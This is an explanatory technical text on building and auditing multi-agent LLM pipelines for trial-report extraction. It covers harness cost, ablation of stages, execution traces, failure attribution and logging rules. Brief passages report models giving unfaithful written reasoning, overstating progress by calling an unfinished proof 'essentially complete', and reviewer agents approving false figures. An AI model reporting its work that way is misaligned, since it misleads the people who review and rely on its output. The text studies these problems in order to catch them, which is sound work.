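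Malena, the simple design, cost $12.12 per run in model time, while a competing system that restarted its agents with fresh contexts cost $1.95. In a long session, the model rereads the whole history at every turn, so the cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens and reading stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens. Rereading then costs $0.08 over 20 turns and about $32 over 400. Starting afresh every 20 turns with a 5,000-token summary would reduce the 400-turn cost to about $2, but could lose information at each handoff.

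This helps explain why the cost studies differ. A single conversation is cheap when it has few turns and its roles share a lot of text, but a long one needs to be split up. In the competitions the difference in cost hardly mattered, because 24 hours on the graphics processor cost between $24 and $85.

### The case that some of it stays outside

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tried to train a model to do the work of a harness itself. They ran a small model inside a search program, recorded everything it did, and trained a second model of the same size on the records. On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, the second model performed well below the first model with its harness. More records, longer training and a different mix of data did not close the gap.

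Three changes narrowed or closed the gap: a larger student model, a simpler harness and longer reasoning. In an arithmetic task with 20 operations, a model trained to write out 19 or 20 steps matched one that wrote fewer steps but used a search program.

Gai's team also proved that, under one assumption, no amount of training can close the gap for a certain class of models. Take a network of *N* points joined by one-way arrows, and ask whether a path leads from one point to another. The model only has to answer whether there is an arrow from *u* to *v*, which amounts to looking up an entry in a table. A short program does the rest:

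```
reached = {start}
while some reached point is unexplored:
    for every point v in the network:
        if MODEL("is there an arrow from this point to v?"):
            add v to reached
answer yes if the target is in reached
```

The program finds every path with at most *N*² questions, whereas a student model has to answer from the whole network at once. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can. This remains true if the length of its reasoning grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, because a circuit could check every possible text that short in parallel. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits cannot solve every path problem, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no student model of this kind can replace the program on all inputs.

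The theorem covers only short reasoning, so it does not apply to current reasoning models, which can write tens of thousands of tokens. It also concerns all possible networks, and a model may do well on the ones that people ask about.

On real competition mathematics, Gai's team arranged calls to Qwen3-1.7B in a tree, with some calls writing solutions and others combining them. The tree solved 43.6% of problems with 85 calls, while the student model solved about 36% in one pass. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, in a test that apparently used a smaller tree of four calls. This is compatible with the competition results. Gai and colleagues kept the model's size fixed, but a new release is often more capable and reasons for longer, and these kinds of change closed the gap in their experiments.

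Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, found that what a harness contributes affects whether training can replace it. They had one model repeatedly rewrite the harness around another model that planned trips. They then trained the second model on its own best runs and tested it with both the original and the improved harness. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on trips not used in development. Differences below about 0.035 could be noise.

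| Model and harness | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original harness | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Untrained, improved harness | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Trained, original harness | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Trained, improved harness | 0.38 | 0.45 |

After training, the larger model no longer needed the improved harness, but the smaller one still benefited from it. On a web-browsing test, however, most of the harness's gain came from showing the model the last two pages in full instead of one, and training on those runs gave no measurable improvement with either harness. Training can teach a model a habit such as keeping notes, but the model still has to see a page to know what is on it.

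Liu, the mathematician who helped to build Rethlas, makes a similar distinction. Detailed instructions and search tricks make up for a model's weaknesses, so they become unnecessary as models improve. Pharos, a successor to Danus for stronger models, dropped several of them. But the value of limiting each agent's context and separating the author from the referee does not obviously depend on the model's strength, and any task longer than the context window needs some harness.

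His evidence is a set of cases. Even with expert guidance, GPT-6 Astra did not find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. Pharos, using the same model, found one in 20 hours without help. GPT-6 Astra also needed many rounds of human guidance on the Manin constant conjecture, which Rethlas proved unaided using the same model, with OSVerify as referee. These cases involve much stronger models than the other studies on this side of the argument. But the developers selected the cases and did not give the model alone an equal amount of computation.

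The better-controlled evidence supports removing search strategies and extra workers when the model is strong and can test its own work. It is less relevant to independent checks, because the machine learning agents could measure their progress on held-back data, whereas a model reading trial reports has no score that would reveal a wrong hazard ratio.

### Removing stages when the model changes

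Since the value of a stage depends on the model, the group repeats its measurements whenever it switches to a new one:

```
1  rerun the best single call on the labelled sample
2  run the full pipeline on the same records
3  remove one stage at a time and run the pipeline again
4  divide the cost of each stage by the errors it prevents
5  keep the stages that cost less per error than an error does
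6  measure what remains on newly labelled reports
```

The single-call prompt is worth revising before the comparison, because instructions that an older model needed may make a new one perform worse. The group also remeasures the judge's error rates.

In removal tests by Tian and colleagues with the 9-billion-parameter model, the parts that gave the model information improved the score more than the parts that checked or constrained it. Removing a file of lessons from earlier runs lowered the score by 0.049, and removing a running record of the task lowered it by 0.088. Removing a forced mid-task review, a check before submission or a set of hard rules changed the score by less than 0.02, which is within the noise.

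Removing one part at a time can still mislead. Those two losses add up to 0.137, but together the two parts raised the score by only 0.076, because the running record helped little without the lessons. Conversely, if two checks catch the same errors, each can look useless while the other is in place, so the group should also try removing such stages together. A small sample can also make a useful stage look useless. With the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the check before submission did not lower the score on the development tasks but lowered it by 0.077 on new ones.

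Random variation limits how small a difference these tests can detect. In Tian's experiments, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.023. With a single run of each version, the researchers trusted only differences of at least 0.07. Averaging four runs halved that threshold to 0.035, and averaging 16 lowered it to 0.02.

The same version's score could also differ by up to 0.05 between nights, so it is best to run both versions on the same day. Choosing the best of several versions adds a bias, because luck has probably raised the winner's score. If the noise in each score has standard deviation *s* and roughly follows a bell curve, the winner of *K* versions looks better than it is by at most *s* × √(2 ln *K*) on average. For ten versions measured once each, that limit is 0.049. The last step of the procedure removes this bias.

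Suppose the group switches to a new model at the same prices and tests it on 400 labelled reports. The costs below include $5 for each review, and the reviewers correct every wrong record they see. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Wrong records left | Records reviewed | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no checks | 12 | 0 | $0.02 |
| Full pipeline | 4 | 24 | $0.39 |
| One extraction call instead of three | 3 | 24 | $0.37 |
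| No code checks | 6 | 21 | $0.35 |
| No judge | 10 | 4 | $0.09 |

Splitting the extraction into three calls no longer helps. A single call is slightly cheaper and leaves one fewer wrong record, so the group drops the split. The code checks prevent two errors at about $8 each, nearly all of which pays for reviews. The judge prevents six at about $20 each. Each error costs $300 to trace, so the group keeps both. If an error cost only $10, the group would keep only the code checks.

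## Tracing an error or a claim through the pipeline

The three-call pipeline leaves about ten wrong records among the 1,000 trial reports, and the group notices them only when something looks odd in the statistical analysis. Someone then has to find out which stage caused each error and which other records share it. This is much easier if the pipeline has kept a *trace*, which stores every stage's input, output, model version, check and verdict.

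### What a trace has to hold

| Stored item | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The report file and the text that software extracted from it | Did the model receive the page it needed? |
| The exact prompt, with its examples and schema | Which rules applied to this record? |
| The model version and settings | Which other records came from the same setup? |
| Every stage's output, before any program tidied it | Where did the wrong value first appear? |
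| The source passage for each value | What was the value based on? |
| Every check's version and verdict, including outvoted ones | Why did the record pass? |
| Rejected attempts | Did a retry introduce the error? |
| Changes by people, with the old value, date and reason | Did a person introduce it? |

The group has to store the outputs because a rerun may produce different ones, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

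Many systems save only outputs, which makes failures harder to explain. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection of runs by three agent systems, including 220 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection includes the input, output and any tool use for every action, along with the agents' configuration. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that, in the TraceElephant work, full traces improved the identification of failures by up to 76.5% over traces with outputs alone.

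### From a wrong effect back to a prompt

Suppose a statistician notices that the database gives a hazard ratio of 0.88 for trial 417, while the trial's own abstract gives 0.82. The trace contains:

```
TREATMENT      prompt version 7
               dose: 20 mg
               p. 2: "One group took 20 mg once daily"

PARTICIPANTS   received the report and "dose: 20 mg"
               assigned to the drug: 202

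RESULT         received the report and "dose: 20 mg"
               effect: 0.88, interval 0.75 to 1.03
               p. 9: "Death, 20 mg v. placebo:
                      0.88 (0.75 to 1.03)"

CODE CHECKS    all passed
JUDGE          4 accept, 1 reject: "dose should be 40 mg"
RETRIES        none
PEOPLE         no changes to the record
```

The result call copied the right number for the dose it received, so the statistician looks one stage further back. The treatment call had the full report, which describes both a 20 mg group and a 40 mg group. Its prompt should have included a rule to record the higher dose, but a team member had deleted it while shortening version 6. The judge identified the mistake in one of its five verdicts, but the pipeline rejects a record only after three such verdicts.

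To test this hypothesis, the group reruns the treatment call with version 6 and gets 40 mg in all five runs. It then gives the result call the corrected dose, and the call returns 0.82. If it had still returned 0.88, the result call would have had a fault of its own. The group can now search for other records made with version 7. If there are 60, and six of those trials compared several doses, someone has to reread six reports instead of 1,000.

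*TelemetrySuffBench* distinguishes the origin of a failure from the first visible deviation and the later symptoms. Here the origin is the deleted rule, the first visible deviation is the 20 mg dose, and the symptom is the hazard ratio. Correcting only the hazard ratio would have left the wrong dose and group size in the record.

### Whether the visible text caused the result

A complete trace makes the steps visible, but the visible text may not have caused the answer, because a model can write out one line of reasoning and reach its answer in another way. A reviewer who reads the trace may also miss the error. A developer has to test separately whether the written reasoning caused the answer and whether reviewers find errors by reading it.

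Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the causal claim in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A Claude model of the time answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways: by reasoning step by step, by writing and answering simpler questions in one context, and by answering each simpler question in a separate context and then combining the answers.

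The researchers then cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend much on the altered text. They also added misleading cues to the input, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Measure | Step by step | Simpler questions, one context | Simpler questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
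| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by inserted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading cues | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

In the tests with inserted mistakes, most of the gain came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers. The protection from misleading cues came from using separate contexts, probably because a call that answers one small question never receives the cue. Separate contexts also reduced accuracy, as described earlier. Even with them, about two thirds of the answers stayed the same after mistakes were inserted, though some of those mistakes may not have mattered to the answer.

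Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, devised a stricter test. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer, such as a grading checklist whose items add up to a score. After the model filled in the checklist, they edited it and asked for the answer again, so they knew what the new answer should be. They tested 12 open-weight models, with built-in reasoning switched off in those that had it.

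In a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but agreed both before and after the checklist was edited only about 49% of the time. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 16% when it had to predict a program's output from an edited record of the program's steps. It could work out the output from the program itself, so it hardly needed the record. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one.

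A reviewer who corrects an intermediate value therefore cannot assume that the final answer will change. Stronger instructions helped only a little in these tests, while having a tool compute the answer from the checklist removed most of the problem. In the trial pipeline, the group's existing dose-conversion code should calculate the daily dose, so that a correction to the quoted text always carries through to it.

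Models can also rely too heavily on earlier text. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave the receiving model enough evidence to answer a question and varied only the message from the previous agent. A wrong message made the model fail on up to 32% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In 94% of the cases the researchers examined, the model repeated the sender's specific mistake. Since models ignore some messages and defer to others, the reliable way to find out what a message did is to change it and run the stage again.

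### Auditing a stage that sees only one message

A stage that receives only the previous message is easy to audit, because that message contains all its information about the case. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) uses such a pipeline. One agent describes a text, another assesses the description, and the last assigns a label from the assessment alone. The software saves the text and all three outputs, so a reviewer can compare each output with the one input used to produce it.

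Pipelines that pass only messages between stages can lose information that later stages need. In *The Decomposition Tax*, re-grounding, which gives a stage the source as well as the message, restored much of the lost accuracy. But it makes the audit harder, because a wrong value could come from either the message or the source.

The group keeps sending the full report to all three calls, even though this makes the audit harder, because a wrong record is worse for it than an extra rerun. The quotation beside each value also usually narrows down the cause of an error.

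### How well software finds the faulty step

*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for automating this, with logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. By August 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had reported 72.3% and 50.0% with a method that filters out irrelevant steps before a model looks for the cause.

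Errors are still much harder to trace in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with a median of 48 steps after the original error. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the paper's own method found the exact step where the error occurred in 24.1% of runs, and the best of five earlier methods found it in 13.2%. With stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the new method reached about 30% on a sample of 200 runs.

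People also disagree about where a failure began. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, but matching their choice exactly is hard when trained annotators differ so widely.

Errors that researchers plant are easier to find than those that occur naturally. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. The method found 90.9% of planted errors and 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. The two tests also differed in the number of steps to choose from (about six in each run with a planted error, about 27 in TraceElephant) and the number of failures to learn from (6,257 planted, 218 natural).

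RecordRoute also transferred poorly to unfamiliar agent software. When Duan and colleagues left each framework out of training in turn, RecordRoute's overall accuracy on the omitted frameworks was 49.0%, compared with 49.4% for a rule that always named the last step.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined why that simple rule does so well. In their simulated customer-service runs, it was right 67 to 96% of the time using position alone. In most of those failures, the agent made no decisive mistake but stopped before finishing, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped. By replaying the runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures of that kind, the rule did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best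 position-only rule.

Looking for a single faulty step can also be the wrong aim. TRAIL, a benchmark described in *CatchBench* (2026), has 148 traces that contain 841 errors, or nearly six per trace. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, built a graph of how types of error depend on one another:

```
1  link A to B if A usually comes first and
   B is more common in runs that contain A
2  repair A in recorded runs and let the model continue
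   from there, with the tools' outputs unchanged
3  mark the link as causal if B now occurs less often
4  in a new trace, find the obvious errors first, then
   look for the errors that the graph links to them
```

For detection, Hou and colleagues also kept strong links in their graph that they had not confirmed by repairing runs. On TRAIL's general assistant tasks, the graph raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for naming error types from 33.5 to 42.1 out of 100. The share of errors for which the model named both the right type and the right place rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%, and on software tasks it stayed near 2%. The researchers had built the graph partly from the traces used in the test. When they rebuilt it without those traces, two other models still gained 8.4 and 2.4 points on error types.

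These tools are more useful for narrowing a failure to a few likely steps than for identifying the one that caused it. On 126 natural failures with about nine steps each, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37.5% of the time, but the right step was among its top three 77.8% of the time. A person could test those three first by rerunning the stages.

### What happened without provenance records

A *provenance record* links a value to the evidence behind it. In *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources*, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured what such records contribute on a task very similar to the trial-report job. Their system, Beaver, extracts data from papers on Alzheimer's disease trials and links each value to a passage, table or figure.

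To improve Beaver's harness, an agent runs the system on a few papers, finds the lowest-scoring stage, reads that stage's stored outputs and provenance records, and proposes a change. It keeps the change only if the score rises. After 34 rounds, the full system scored 81.0 out of 100 for agreement with expert-prepared records, compared with 70.7 for a version without provenance records.

The scoring ignored the provenance records, so the 10.3-point loss reflects worse data. Zhang and Liu argue that the records made failures easier to diagnose, which led to better changes. The records may also have helped the extraction directly, since on one paper the version without them merged separate groups of patients. The test used only 23 papers, and the agent had developed the harness on eight of them, so the size of the effect on new papers is uncertain.

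### The fact graph in Danus

A trace of a single record is short enough to read in full, but a long mathematical proof needs a map of which results depend on which. Danus, the mathematics system whose agents share accepted lemmas, stores this map as a *fact graph*. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as a statement together with a proof that the verifier has accepted. An arrow from one fact to another means that the second fact's proof uses the first fact. In the project with 3,157 stored facts, the graph held 8,616 dependencies, in chains up to 54 facts deep.

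If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it and everything that rests on it:

```
REVOKE(fact):
    remove the fact
    for each remaining fact whose proof uses it:
        REVOKE(that fact)
```

Facts that do not depend on the error stay in place, so the agents lose only the affected work. Liu and colleagues report that they rarely needed to revoke anything, and that when they did, the usual cause was an error in a published source. Liu reports that Pharos, the successor to Danus, revoked one of 273 facts in a later project and then proved it again.

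The same idea works for trial 417:

```
             +--> participants assigned (202) ---+
             |                                   |
dose 20 mg --+--> serious adverse events --------+--> pooled
             |                                   |    analysis
             +--> effect and interval -----------+
```

Revoking the dose removes four other fields and the trial's contribution to the pooled analysis. The registration number, condition and comparison treatment remain. This works only if the pipeline has recorded every dependency. If the software had not recorded that the participants call used the dose, the figure of 202 would stay in the database.

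A paper written from a graph of correct facts can still be incorrect. When an agent turns the facts into prose, it shortens proofs and adds connecting steps that the verifier has never checked. Danus therefore sends the whole draft back to the verifier. It also restricts how agents write progress reports, because a model may otherwise call an argument "essentially complete" when a necessary condition is still unproved. Such a report would mislead a reviewer who relied on it instead of the graph.

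### Supervising steps as well as results

As tasks get harder, people become less able to judge a finished answer, but they may still be able to judge the steps that led to it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting faithful reasoning. Checking the steps can also reveal that a correct answer came from bad reasoning, which may fail on the next case, and it can catch an error before later stages build on it.

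*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) provides evidence for checking early. In its pipeline, one agent extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a report, and a fourth reviews the report without access to the filings. The researchers altered 346 numbers after the first stage. GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. In the paper's example, the second agent uses a false cost figure of $71.2 billion to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third writes about pressure on costs, and the fourth praises the reasoning as sound.

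Singh and Pawar also had a program check the numbers against reference data. When it ran after each stage and passed on corrections, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end. Much of that difference arose because the check at the end could not correct the errors it found.

The same study supports the main objection to supervising steps, that reviewers may approve any step that looks plausible. Even in the first agent's output, where errors were easiest to see, the models caught between 71 and 98% of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost that is wrong by 15% can look normal. A stronger model helps, but a reviewer still has to check the filing to know which of two plausible numbers it contains.

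Some failures are not visible in the steps. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to judge whether customer-service runs had succeeded. The model labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a run could end with a polite message whether or not it had succeeded.

The steps for trial 417 would also have looked reasonable to most reviewers, because every quotation was genuine. A reviewer needed both the rule about doses and the report itself to catch the error. The group therefore has its reviewers check steps against the source. It also still measures the accuracy of finished records on labelled reports, which would reveal faults that reviewers of single steps tend to miss.

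### Record-keeping duties

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and grading students. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

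The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not specifically require every log to include prompts, stage outputs or source passages, so a log could meet the general duty without holding enough to trace how one field came to be wrong.

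The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so developers have to check which date applies. The trial-report pipeline is probably outside these rules, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Six months would be too short for the group in any case, because other researchers may question a published analysis years later. The group therefore keeps the traces as long as it keeps the data.
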